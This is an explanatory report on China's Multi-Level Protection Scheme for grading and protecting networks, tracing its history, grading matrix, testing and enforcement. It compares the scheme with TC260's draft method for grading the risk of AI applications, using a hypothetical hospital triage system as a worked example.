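# China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme as a Precedent for Grading AI Risk

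## What the Multi-Level Protection Scheme is and how it developed

The Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS, 等级保护) is China's mandatory system for securing computer networks and information systems. The organisation that operates a system assigns it to one of five levels, according to how much harm damage to it would cause, and must protect it to the standard for that level. The levels range from 1, where damage would hurt only the interests of particular people and organisations, to 5, where it would do especially grave harm to national security. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, runs the scheme. Operators register systems at level 2 and above with the local police, who regularly inspect those at levels 3 and 4.

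The comparison with AI regulation comes from a draft method for classifying and grading the security of AI applications, which TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released for comment on 15 July 2026 (Mok 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*). TC260 also helped the police ministry write national standards for MLPS after 2007, according to *中国网络安全等级保护制度理解与实施*, an English-language textbook on the scheme. It is unclear whether the draft's design derives from MLPS, and TC260 is not known to have said that it copied the scheme.

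A hypothetical hospital group uses an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency and holds the records of two million people. MLPS covers that system regardless of what TC260 decides about AI, because it is an information system on a network in China. The group must grade it, just as it must grade its payroll system.

### From one clause to a working procedure, 1994–2007

Chinese offices and universities began using computers during the 1980s, and viruses such as Brain had appeared by the end of the decade. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) set up a computer security division and began drafting law. This led to the *Computer Information System Security Protection Regulations of the People’s Republic of China*, which the State Council issued on 18 February 1994, two months before the country's first connection to the internet. MLPS grew out of Article 9, whose first sentence reads,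 in translation: "A security hierarchy is implemented for computer information system protection." (Other translators use "tiered", "ranked", "classified" or "multi-level" protection.) The second sentence makes the MPS, together with other departments, responsible for defining the levels and writing the detailed rules.

The State Council did not set the number of levels, the criteria for choosing between them or a deadline. Article 20 already allowed the police to warn an operator or shut down its machines for violating the level protection system, although no levels existed until several years later. The State Council left the clause on level protection unchanged when it revised the regulations in 2011, as the Chinese text of its *中华人民共和国计算机信息系统安全保护条例* (1994) confirms.

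The State Quality Technical Supervision Bureau introduced the levels in a mandatory national standard, *Classified Criteria for Security Protection of Computer Information System* (1999). According to its foreword, the standard was prepared "by reference to" DoD 5200.28-STD, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book. The department issued the Orange Book in 1983 and reissued it under that number in 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations*.

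The drafters borrowed a scale of technical strength. At level 1, users decide who may read their files. At level 2, the system also keeps an audit trail of each user's actions. Both levels have counterparts in the Orange Book's division C, which the *Orange Book Appendices* describe as discretionary protection with auditing added. From level 3, the system attaches security labels to data, and at level 4 a user can read a file only with a clearance at least as high as the file's label. By level 5, developers must also search for covert channels, which are paths a program could use to leak data in violation of the security policy.

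A hospital could have used the 1999 standard to work out how strong its defences were, but not how strong they ought to be, because the standard did not consider harm. Grading by consequences came five years later, in the *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004), which the Ministry of Public Security and three other agencies issued after a party and government policy paper of 2003. The document described China's information security work, a decade after Article 9, as weak and still at an early stage, with little or no protection for even the most important networks. It set out five levels defined by the damage that would follow from a system's destruction, and a plan to introduce them over about three years, with one year for preparation, one for the most important networks and one for everybody else.

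The rollout nearly kept to its planned schedule. The Ministry of Public Security's *Information Security Multi-Level Protection Management Rules (Trial)* (2006) appeared in January 2006. The ministry's final version, *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), replaced them on 22 June 2007 and gave operators 180 days to grade their existing systems. Operators therefore had until December 2007 just to choose a level, about three months after the entire rollout was supposed to be finished.

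In 2004 a system whose loss would do limited harm to national security could be graded level 2, but since 2007 any harm to national security has meant level 3 or higher. The 2007 rules were also the first text to set out the whole routine of grading, filing, testing and inspection for operators. The penalties were mild. An operator who ignored an order to correct a fault faced a warning and a report to its superior department, with heavier punishment under other laws only if grave harm resulted.

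### The 2017 law and the 2019 standards

Until 2017 the scheme rested on cabinet regulations and ministerial rules. The Cybersecurity Law then gave it a statutory basis. The national legislature's standing committee adopted the law on 7 November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. Article 21 obliged every "network operator" to meet MLPS requirements. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2019), that term covers any entity that uses a network to operate or to provide services. The article sets basic duties. Operators must name a responsible person, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data.

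A law at that level needs detailed regulations under it, and the MPS published a draft on 27 June 2018. The ministry said it would finish the text by the end of 2019, but no report of its adoption has appeared since. The State Council's legislative agenda for 2026, summarised in MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), includes faster work on cybersecurity legislation in general, which might cover the MLPS regulation. For now, the 2007 ministerial rules apparently still supply the procedure for the 2017 law.

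The technical side moved faster. On 13 May 2019 the State Administration for Market Regulation released three national standards, in force from 1 December that year, which people in the field call MLPS 2.0. The central one is *GB/T 22239-2019* (2019), the catalogue of baseline requirements. Its chapters for levels 1 to 4 each set out general requirements, followed by four sets of extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems. The level 5 chapter has only a heading and the word "omitted". If the hospital group rents cloud servers, for instance, it must check that the provider's MLPS level is at least as high as that of the system it wants to host there. The catalogue has no extra set for AI, so the triage system would have to meet the general requirements plus whichever of the four sets fits its hardware.

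Splitting the scheme between law and standards makes it harder to keep the two consistent. 郗 and 柳 (2026) surveyed how Chinese cybersecurity legislation cites technical standards and found that the two often stop matching when one changes. The 2007 rules are a fair example because Article 12 refers operators to a list of standards by their 2006 edition numbers.

| Principle | Working rule | Interval |
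|---|---|---|
| State Council calls for graded protection, February 1994 | Standard with five technical levels takes effect, January 2001 | 6 years 10 months |
| State Council calls for graded protection, February 1994 | Final rules on grading, filing and inspection, June 2007 | 13 years 4 months |
| Cybersecurity Law takes effect, June 2017 | MLPS 2.0 standards take effect, December 2019 | 2 years 6 months |
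| MPS publishes draft MLPS regulations, June 2018 | No final version reported by December 2026 | Over 8 years so far |

The second round of standards probably went quickly because the ministry was revising a working scheme that already had testing bodies and police units, which the first round had to create. MLPS spent most of its first thirteen years as only a principle, so the short interval in the third row is a poor guide to how long a new grading system takes.

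### The police, the internet regulator and critical infrastructure

The 1994 regulations put the MPS in charge of computer security nationwide, and for twenty years it had no serious rival. In 2014 the leadership created the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator meant to coordinate the many agencies involved. The Cybersecurity Law made the CAC responsible for overall coordination and left the police, the telecommunications regulator and others to supervise "within the scope of their respective duties", without settling where those duties end.

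The dispute that followed was largely about a second system, which the same law introduced to protect critical information infrastructure. This means the networks behind sectors such as energy, transport, finance and public services, where failure or a data leak could severely endanger national security or people's livelihoods. Operators of these networks must also run background checks on key staff, hold regular emergency drills, test their security every year and store personal information inside mainland China. Their purchases of products that may affect national security must pass a review that the CAC organises.

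For three years it was unclear how this system related to MLPS. The MPS settled the question in guidance dated 22 September 2020, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities* (2020). MLPS is the minimum requirement, under which every operator grades its networks, files them and has them tested. Operators of critical infrastructure do this first, then meet a further set of standards.

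The two schemes also classify systems differently. Under MLPS, the operator proposes its own level and the police check it. For critical infrastructure, the authority in charge of a sector writes criteria, reports them to the MPS, draws up the list and notifies the operators on it. Our hospital group would therefore propose an MLPS level for its triage system, but the sector authority would decide whether the system was critical infrastructure. A high MLPS level would not by itself make it so, because the guidance treats critical infrastructure and networks at level 3 and above as separate priorities.

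Graham Webster and Paul Triolo, who introduced the translation for DigiChina, took the guidance as a sign that the MPS had gained significant authority and now "primarily owns" the protection of critical infrastructure. They noted that it rarely mentions the CAC. That is suggestive, but because the MPS wrote the document, it is weak evidence that the CAC has lost authority. The CAC kept its procurement reviews. Its party office was also a principal drafter of the latest amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. This division of authority matters for AI because TC260 wrote its AI safety frameworks under the CAC's guidance, while the police run MLPS.

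Newer rules for particular sectors keep adding requirements without removing any. In July 2026, China's central bank and three other financial regulators proposed cybersecurity rules for the whole financial industry. Lawyers at Han Kun point out in *统一底线与协同监管* (段, 权 and colleagues, 2026) that these would not replace either MLPS or the rules protecting critical infrastructure. A bank would have to comply with all three.

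### The law as amended in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026. It moved the MLPS article from Article 21 to Article 23, as Eduverse's *China — Cybersecurity Law, as amended 2025* notes, so older commentary uses the old number. The English translation of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) apparently also uses the old number in Article 36, which refers operators of critical infrastructure to "Article 21", although that article now deals with publicity campaigns.

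The fines have changed far more than the duties. Before 2026, an ordinary network operator that neglected its protection duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,300), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The maximum is now 2 million yuan if the consequences are grave, and the law lists a large-scale data leak as an example. If the hospital group lost its two million records through such neglect, this higher maximum would probably apply, and the managers directly responsible could each be fined up to 200,000 yuan. The maximum for critical infrastructure has risen from 1 million to 10 million yuan.

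Article 20 is new and, as Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported, the first in the law to deal specifically with AI. Most of it directs the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity. It also commits the state to better ethical norms, stronger risk monitoring and assessment, and security supervision. Article 20 sets no levels or grading and places no duties on anyone who runs an AI system. Only two articles separate it from the MLPS clause, yet the two clauses do not refer to each other. Lawmakers had an obvious opportunity to extend graded protection to AI by statute and did not take it.

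Speakers at the MLPS annual technical meeting in Chengdu in January 2026 nonetheless discussed the risks of generative AI, as 马 (2026) reported in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*. The engineer Wu Jiangxing argued in his talk, which had no regulatory force, that regulators need ways to measure, supervise and respond to AI security before they will dare to regulate it.

New MPS inspection rules give the police more direct access to AI systems. The rules, which Mok (2026) dates to 6 August 2026 in *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security*, took effect on 1 October and replaced a set from 2018. Officers may inspect online, remotely or on site, and may run penetration tests where applicable, according to USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026). The rules also bring algorithms more explicitly within the scope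 of inspection, as MLex reported in *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026). An officer checking the hospital group's network may therefore also ask about the software that ranks its patients.

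## How a network is graded and protected under the scheme

An operator grades a system before securing it, because the level determines which defences the system needs. The National Health Commission's *医疗卫生机构网络安全管理办法* (2022), which two other health agencies also signed, sets out the procedure for hospitals. A hospital chooses a level for a new network while planning it. It then obtains approval, files the level with the police, fixes weaknesses, commissions tests and submits to inspection.

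### Defining the system

The grading method comes from GB/T 22240-2020, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2020), in force since November 2020. TC260, the committee behind the draft AI grading method, also proposed this standard and is responsible for it, according to the foreword in Code of China's *Information security technology-Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020).

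Operators grade information systems, network infrastructure and collections of data. The National Radio and Television Administration's *广播电视网络安全等级保护定级指南* (2020), which adapts the national guide for broadcasters, sets three conditions for an information system. The system must have a definite body responsible for its security, run a relatively independent business application and contain several connected resources, so a single server would not qualify.

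The hospital group's triage software, the servers it runs on and the patient records it uses would form one system. If the group rents space in a public cloud, it grades that system and the cloud provider grades its own platform separately.

### The grading matrix

A system's level depends on whose interests would suffer if it were damaged and how badly. Damage includes loss of function and the leak, loss, destruction or alteration of data. The broadcasting standard reproduces the national matrix of these two factors, as does the Guangdong Computer Information Network Security Association's guide for the province's hospitals, *医疗机构信息系统等级保护定级工作指南* (2023).

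| Whose interests are harmed | Ordinary damage | Serious damage | Particularly serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Damage is ordinary if an organisation works less well but its main functions continue. It is serious if the organisation's capacity drops markedly and its main functions suffer severely, and particularly serious if those functions stop or nearly stop. Each degree also has its own level of legal trouble, financial loss and social effect. These definitions contain no figures. The national guide suggests considering the area a service covers, its number of users or its volume of business, but two careful operators could still judge the same failure differently.

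In the first row, even "particularly serious damage" to individuals, in Code of China's translation, cannot take a system above level 2 unless it also harms the public or national security. The Ministry of Public Security's *Regulations on Levels of Cyber Security Protection (Draft for Solicitation of Comments)* (2018) would have raised such cases to level 3. The draft otherwise left the grading criteria much as they were in 2007, according to Conventus Law (2018). The draft never became law, and the national guide, issued two years after it, kept the limit at level 2.

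The matrix leaves out the likelihood of an attack. A system on an isolated network gets the same level as one open to the internet if damage to either would do the same harm. A hospital considers outside threats later, when it decides how to fix the problems testers found.

Operators use the matrix twice, first to grade the system's information by what would happen if someone leaked or altered it, and then to grade its service by what would happen if it stopped working. The higher grade becomes the system's level. A public website with no confidential data might therefore reach level 3 because many people depend on it, and a little-used archive might reach level 3 because of the records it holds.

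### Grading the triage system

Suppose the hospital group's main hospital is tertiary, the highest of China's three hospital grades, which are separate from MLPS levels. The group first grades the information. If an attacker published two million medical records, the harm to individual patients would justify level 2 at most. But a leak that large would probably also seriously damage the public interest, which makes the information level 3.

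The service is graded next. The broadcasting standard counts disruption to medical and health work as harm to social order. If the triage system failed, or an attacker rearranged its rankings, emergency departments would have to sort patients by hand while a queue built up. That fits the definition of serious damage, so the service is also graded level 3. Level 4 would require something close to a collapse of emergency care, which is hard to argue while nurses can still do triage. It would be easier to justify for a group that ran every emergency department in a large city.

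The triage system is therefore level 3. Two local documents support this grade, though neither binds hospitals nationwide. The Guangdong guide lists triage management and emergency clinical systems among clinical services, and scores those services at 3 in a tertiary hospital. In one Shanghai district, *2023年金山区卫生健康网络安全和信息化工作要点* (上海市金山区卫生健康委员会, 2023) requires hospitals' core systems, and any system holding citizens' personal information, to pass a level 3 test.

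The level depends on how the group describes the harm. If a patient died because an attacker had altered the rankings, the death would justify only level 2 as harm to an individual, but the same attack supports level 3 if the group describes it as disruption to an emergency department.

### Approval and filing

An operator that grades its system at level 1 can finalize the grade without outside review. For level 2 and above, it must ask security experts and specialists in its field to review the grade, then submit the result to its industry's authority, if there is one, for approval. Finally, the police review the filing. If they reject it, the operator must grade the system again.

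The Ministry of Public Security's 2007 rules allow 30 days for filing, counted from the choice of a level for an existing system and from the start of operation for a new one. The 2022 health rules give hospitals only ten working days from settling the level, and also require them to tell the health authority above them. In the Shanghai district, no hospital system may go live until it has passed an outside test and obtained its filing certificate.

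A level can change. If the hospital group extended its triage system to other cities, a failure might do more harm, and the group would have to grade the system again.

### Protection, testing and inspection

Once the operator knows the system's level, it compares the system with the baseline requirements in GB/T 22239-2019 and fixes any shortfalls. A testing body that meets the ministry's conditions then checks the work. The time between checks depends on the level. The health rules set intervals for level 2, which the general rules omit.

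| Level | Expert review and police filing | Testing, 2007 general rules | Testing, 2022 hospital rules | Police inspection, 2007 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not required | No interval | No interval | No interval |
| 2 | Required | No interval | Every 3 years with data on over 100,000 people, otherwise every 5 | No interval |
| 3 | Required | Every year | Every year | Every year |
| 4 | Required | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 6 months |
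| 5 | Required | According to special security needs | No interval | By a body the state designates |

These are minimum frequencies. Hospitals must also check their own networks every year by reviewing documents, scanning for vulnerabilities and running penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

At level 3, the group would have to commission at least six outside tests of its triage system over six years. At level 2 it would need only two, which are required because the system holds data on more than 100,000 people. It would also avoid the fixed yearly police inspection and the duty to keep spare capacity for critical network links and equipment. Under the baseline requirements for level 3, users must log in with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a cryptographic token, and the group must back up important data off-site in real time. At level 2, one kind of proof is enough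 and the backup can run in scheduled batches.

At level 2, the group would still need expert review, a police filing and yearly self-checks. It would have to assess the security risks of its AI before launch, since the health rules require this for any service that uses new technology, whatever its level. It would also have to spend at least 5% of the budget of any new IT project on security.

The ministry changed filing and testing in two letters to operators, dated 8 March and 27 April 2025, which the security company NSFOCUS (绿盟) summarised in *网络安全 2026* (2026). Operators must now update their filings and report on the data they hold. Testers used to give a score out of 100, but now report that a system conforms, basically conforms or does not conform. Their reports must also include an appendix on major risks and what the operator has done about them.

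The letters also explain how to grade and test level 5 systems. A level 5 grade is now an important but not decisive factor in whether a system is critical infrastructure.

### What the police have enforced

In September 2026 the ministry published results from that year's enforcement campaign, which 新京报's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) reported. The police carried out more than 7,900 checks for security risks and had about 38,000 risks and vulnerabilities corrected. They also handled about 38,000 administrative cases against organisations that neglected their duties to protect networks, data or personal information. Cases outnumbered checks by almost five to one, so many probably didn't start with a check. Several of the published examples started with a tip from another government department.

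The total combines duties under several laws. It does not show how many cases involved MLPS, which levels the systems had, or how many had passed a test. It is good evidence that the police are active, but it provides little evidence that graded systems are safer. Testing whether they are would require breach rates for similar systems at different levels, or for systems before and after grading, and the ministry's figures include neither.

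A technology company in Qingdao had no firewall or intrusion detection on one of its platforms and had not kept the required network logs. Criminals took control of the platform and used it to make fraudulent phone calls. In Nanchang, criminals misused a credit centre's text-message service to send more than 140,000 illegal gambling messages to over 70,000 phone numbers. The centre neither activated its emergency plan nor reported the incident, and the police penalised both the centre and the manager responsible.

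Penalties are often light when the police find a weakness before anyone has exploited it. A company in Ningde had incomplete security rules and risked letting unauthorised people reach its core equipment. The police gave it a warning and a deadline to fix the problem (新华网, *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案*, 2026). They could have added a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $7,100) under the amended Cybersecurity Law. The fine rises to 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if an operator refuses to make corrections or its neglect has harmful consequences. The maximum of 2 million yuan applies only when the consequences are grave.

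新华网's *公安网安部门公布多起不履行数据安全保护义务案* (2026) describes a recent case that closely resembles the hospital example. Police in Zhangzhou found that staff at a medical institution could exceed their access rights in its information system, and that some had exported more than 1,800 work records to an internet-connected computer without effective protection. The police penalised the institution under the Data Security Law, which makes MLPS the foundation for protecting data handled over networks. The hospital group could therefore face penalties under either law for the same poor access controls.

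### Under-grading and splitting

A higher level costs more, so operators have a reason to choose a low one. The main safeguard against this is a series of reviews by experts, the industry authority and the police. These reviews are weaker because the operator convenes the experts and supplies the description of harm that all the reviewers rely on. Nobody else has to review an operator's decision to place a system at level 1.

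Some authorities reduce this discretion by setting minimum levels. The broadcasting standard lists dozens of types of system and suggests a level for each, and broadcasters may not go below that level. For instance, a national broadcaster's transmission system is level 4, and a county broadcaster's is level 3.

Local guides can also lower a system's level. The Guangdong guide reproduces the national matrix, but its scoring table gives any harm to individuals a 1, even serious harm, which the matrix puts at level 2. This makes no difference to the triage system, because its service scores 3. It could matter for a small primary hospital, whose clinical services also score 1. If a leak of the hospital's records would seriously harm patients but not the wider public, the guide would put the system at level 1, without the expert review and police filing that level 2 requires under the national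 matrix. Most of the organisations that drafted the guide were hospitals, which might explain the lower score, though it could equally be a simplification.

Operators may also leave out minor systems. A company in Longyan left its visitor register unprotected because it thought a system outside its core business carried no risk. The police replied that any system that processes data must follow MLPS requirements, whatever its size.

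Splitting a system is another way to lower its level. The hospital group could divide its two million records among 25 databases of 80,000 people each and argue that the loss of any one would do only ordinary damage to the public interest. Each database would then be level 2 and fall below the 100,000-person threshold, so it would need testing only every five years.

The rules on defining a system are meant to prevent this. Twenty-five databases serving one operator's triage service would hardly count as independent applications, and the national guide tells operators to grade large data collections together with their platforms when the same body is responsible for both. The Guangdong guide also advises hospitals to combine systems that they can manage together. But the broadcasting standard allows operators to split very large systems so that they can concentrate protection where it matters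 most. Reviewers have to judge whether a split is legitimate, and they may see only the part that the operator has filed.

### Paper compliance

A system can pass its yearly test and still be insecure for the rest of the year. Testers can confirm that a hospital has access rules, but they will not be there when a nurse copies patient files to an unprotected computer to save time. Hospitals that are short of security specialists may also treat the certificate as the goal.

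The 2025 changes appear to respond to this problem. NSFOCUS interprets the new appendix on major risks as a shift from passing a compliance check to continuous protection. NSFOCUS is a security vendor and benefits from more demanding tests. Still, its interpretation fits the changes it describes, such as more detailed penetration testing. It is less clear that three verdicts are better than a score. They make it harder to treat a few extra points as progress, but they also hide differences between systems that receive the same verdict.

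The published police cases do not show how common paper compliance is. The reports do not mention whether the Qingdao company or the Zhangzhou institution had a valid certificate. If either had one, the tests missed basic faults or the faults appeared later. Otherwise, the organization had ignored the scheme, and better tests would not have helped.

### Foreign companies and access to data

Foreign companies in China also worry that the scheme gives the state a way into their data, because testers and police learn how a company's network is built and where it is weak. The 2007 rules add to this concern by requiring that systems at level 3 and above be tested by bodies with Chinese owners and staff. They also direct operators of these systems to choose security products from Chinese-controlled manufacturers, with core technology under Chinese intellectual property. A foreign hospital group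 with a level 3 triage system could not use its usual auditor from abroad for the official test.

Chinese law restricts what testers and officials may do with what they learn. The 2007 rules oblige testing bodies to protect trade secrets and personal privacy, and the Cybersecurity Law allows authorities to use information from this work only to protect network security. The Ministry of Public Security's *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, the consultation draft of the 2026 inspection rules, also required police to announce the time and scope of penetration tests in advance and forbade them to disrupt the systems they tested.

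Routine grading and filing do not require a company to hand over its customer records. Even in the data survey introduced in 2025, operators report on their data rather than supply a copy, so the fear that MLPS automatically opens every database to the police is exaggerated. Concern about inspections is more reasonable, because the ministry that promises restraint also writes the procedures and carries out the inspections, and a foreign company would have few practical ways to check how officials later used what they found.

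## How AI applications are graded, and what the method shares with the scheme

TC260's draft grading standard would give the hospital group's triage system an AI risk grade alongside its MLPS level. The MLPS level reflects the harm that would follow if somebody damaged the system. The AI risk grade would also count harm the system could cause without being attacked, for example by ranking heart attacks too low.

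### From networks to data to AI

Chinese regulators call the general approach "classification and grading" (分类分级), which means sorting things by kind and then by seriousness. Article 21 of the 2021 Data Security Law applies it to data, with grades based on the data's importance to the economy and society and on the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. The law covers harm to national security, the public interest, and individuals and organisations, which closely matches the three rows of the MLPS matrix.

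China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, provide for classified and graded supervision but define no grades. That October, the CAC published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's position on international AI policy. 郭 and 冯 (2026), in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, quote its call for classified and graded management and a system to test and assess risk levels.

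Two years later, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency extended the approach to government offices in their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Departments are to develop graded governance for their large models and must also grade the data those models use, so a single chatbot can be subject to two gradings in addition to any MLPS grading.

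### The three frameworks

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English copy from a European project that tracks Chinese standards. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, the framework proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios. It did not include a scale for these grades.

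Framework 2.0 introduced the risk grades on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on the application scenario, which is the setting in which people use the AI; the level of intelligence, which is how capable it is; and the scale, which is how widely people use it. The triage system works in a sensitive setting on a fairly large scale, and its level of intelligence depends on how much it does without a nurse.

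*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the grading system as rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 left the detail to others, asking each sector's regulators to adapt the system and, ten days after releasing the framework, inviting organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, keeps the same three criteria in its opening principles and adds that countermeasures should match the grade. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that this version stresses grading more than earlier versions did, but did not identify any change to the grades themselves. Most of the new material seems to be elsewhere. The appendix on grading principles takes up three pages of the Chinese text, while the appendix on managing AI agents, which can carry out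 tasks on their own, takes up nine.

### Grading the triage system under the draft standard

The draft standard of July 2026 turns these principles into a procedure for developers and operators. China Briefing, published by the business consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, describes it in detail.

The group first classifies the application by scenario, task and capability. The scenario is healthcare. The task is decision support if nurses use the ranking as advice, but it would be closer to autonomous control if the software sent patients to treatment rooms by itself. The capability depends on how advanced and autonomous the model is. The draft classifies by task where the frameworks list scale. Scale probably still matters, because a failure that affects more patients is more severe. Framework 3.0 came out two months after the draft and did not adopt its list.

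Next, the group looks for risks. An appendix to the draft lists them under five domains, which the group might fill in as follows.

| Domain | What could go wrong | Evidence of how likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker rearranges the queue or steals records | Penetration tests, past intrusions |
| Information | The system attaches a false history to a patient | Checks of its output against records |
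| Physical world | A patient with a heart attack waits too long | Rate of dangerous under-ranking in trials |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Nurses stop questioning the ranking | How often nurses overrule known errors |
| Ethics | The system ranks one group of patients too low | Error rates compared across groups |

The group then judges how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The highest result sets the grade for the whole application, so good data security could not offset a tendency to miss heart attacks.

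China Briefing reports no numerical thresholds for likelihood or severity, so the group would have to use judgement. A grade of low or moderate would be hard to defend for software whose mistakes can kill. A grade of extremely serious also seems wrong while nurses can overrule the ranking and keep working without it. That leaves considerable or major, and the choice would probably depend on how often the system under-ranks dangerously ill patients. A hospital could use good trial data to argue for the lower grade, but nothing in the reported procedure would prevent a hospital with no data from arguing for it on optimistic assumptions.

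A patient's death counts for more under the draft than under MLPS, which caps harm to individuals at level 2. The draft has a domain for physical harm, and China Briefing mentions no such cap. The draft can also capture mistakes that do not affect an MLPS level. If the model were perfectly secure but poor at recognising strokes, it would have the same MLPS level as a good one.

### What a risk grade triggers

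A high risk grade currently triggers no legal duty, because the frameworks are guidance and the grading standard is still a draft. China Briefing expects the final version to be a recommended standard (GB/T), as is normal for national standards of this type. It says high grades could later bring stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements.

Voluntary standards can still influence how regulators apply binding laws. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators could measure companies against Framework 3.0 when supervising them (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). China Briefing suggests that state-owned enterprises might also write the grading standard into their tenders. A supplier could then need a grade to win a contract long before any law required one.

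The consultation's closing date is uncertain. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, both give 13 September 2027. China Briefing takes the 14-month window as a sign that TC260 expects many comments from industry. A mistake in the year seems more likely, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft's release, the usual minimum consultation period for Chinese national standards. If so, the consultation closed the day before Framework 3.0 came out, and companies planning around the 2027 date can no longer comment.

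An earlier TC260 draft practice guide, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (January 2026), shows how the committee might use the grades. It covers an AI application from planning to retirement. An operator identifies the application's risks with the help of Framework 2.0, then assigns it one of the five grades. The operator also assesses the "capability maturity" of each organisation that builds, deploys or runs the application, meaning how well that organisation can manage AI security. Each organisation's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk grade. If the hospital group grades its triage system as considerable, the third grade, a software supplier at maturity level 2 would have to reach level 3, or the group would have to replace it.

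The guide attaches no other specific consequence to a grade, and its remaining measures apply to applications generally. Operators should repeat their safety tests every year and have plans for a person to take over, for returning to an earlier version and for shutting the system down. Where AI contributes to major decisions, testers should check whether the results can be explained and whether they withstand tampering with the input. The guide also encourages operators to arrange relief in advance for victims of serious accidents, payable without first settling who was at fault. The triage system would need most of these precautions at any grade.

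More specific rules for hospitals may follow. In July 2026, TC260's AI working group voted to send six sector guides, including one for health, out for public comment, according to 每日新闻摘录's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a repost on the Sina portal. The group also discussed a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents. If the triage software began ordering tests or assigning beds by itself, that standard could matter more to the hospital than the software's risk grade.

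### A second scale with four grades

An industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, also grades AI risk, separately from TC260. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved it in July 2026, and it is scheduled to take effect on 1 November. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies. 宋 (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reports that the standard sorts risks into four grades: low, medium, high and severe. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, like the GB/T series.

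The industry standard grades each risk an organisation finds, whereas the TC260 draft also produces one grade for the whole application. The industry standard's published examples focus on harm to organisations. A small financial loss or limited damage to reputation is graded low, and a halt to critical business or a leak of key data is severe, the highest of the four grades. If a triage failure stopped the emergency department from working, the group could reasonably call that risk severe. Under the TC260 draft, the application might be graded only considerable or major if the same failure was unlikely enough.

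The group could therefore rate a risk "severe" in one document and an application "considerable" in another without contradicting itself. No official table converts one scale to the other. A hospital buying AI software would need to ask which standard each supplier had used before comparing their grades.

### The evidence for borrowing from MLPS

The January practice guide contains the strongest documentary link to MLPS. One of its basic principles calls for "graded protection" (分级保护) of AI applications, which differs by one character from the Chinese name of MLPS (等级保护). An annex tells operators to build and test their systems according to MLPS requirements and lists the scheme's baseline catalogue, GB/T 22239, and its grading guide, GB/T 22240.

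The annex shows that the drafters had MLPS in mind, but it presents the scheme as a separate duty, alongside the rules on personal information, data security, encryption and critical infrastructure. For the AI risk grades, the guide refers operators to national standards on grading AI applications. It does not refer them to GB/T 22240 or explain how to convert an MLPS level into a risk grade. The wording is also weak evidence of a link, because the 2007 MLPS rules already use "graded protection" for a different arrangement, which covers systems holding state secrets.

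The frameworks provide less support for the idea that the grading method drew on MLPS. TC260 named the Global AI Governance Initiative as the basis for Framework 1.0. Neither the principles of Framework 3.0 nor its account of risks inherent in AI mentions MLPS. SESEC and China Briefing describe the grading work without saying that it drew on the scheme, and China Briefing compares it with the EU's AI Act. Chinese drafters have acknowledged such influences before, as they did with the Orange Book in 1999.

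The case for borrowing therefore rests mainly on design.

| Feature | MLPS | TC260's AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Five levels | Five risk grades |
| Object | Information systems, networks and collections of data | AI applications |
| Basis | Whose interests suffer and how badly | Likelihood and severity of each risk |
| Combining results | Higher of the information and service grades | Highest result |
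| Who assigns the grade | Operator | Developer or operator |
| Outside check on the grade | Experts, industry authority and police from level 2 | None reported |
| Police filing | From level 2 | None reported |
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |

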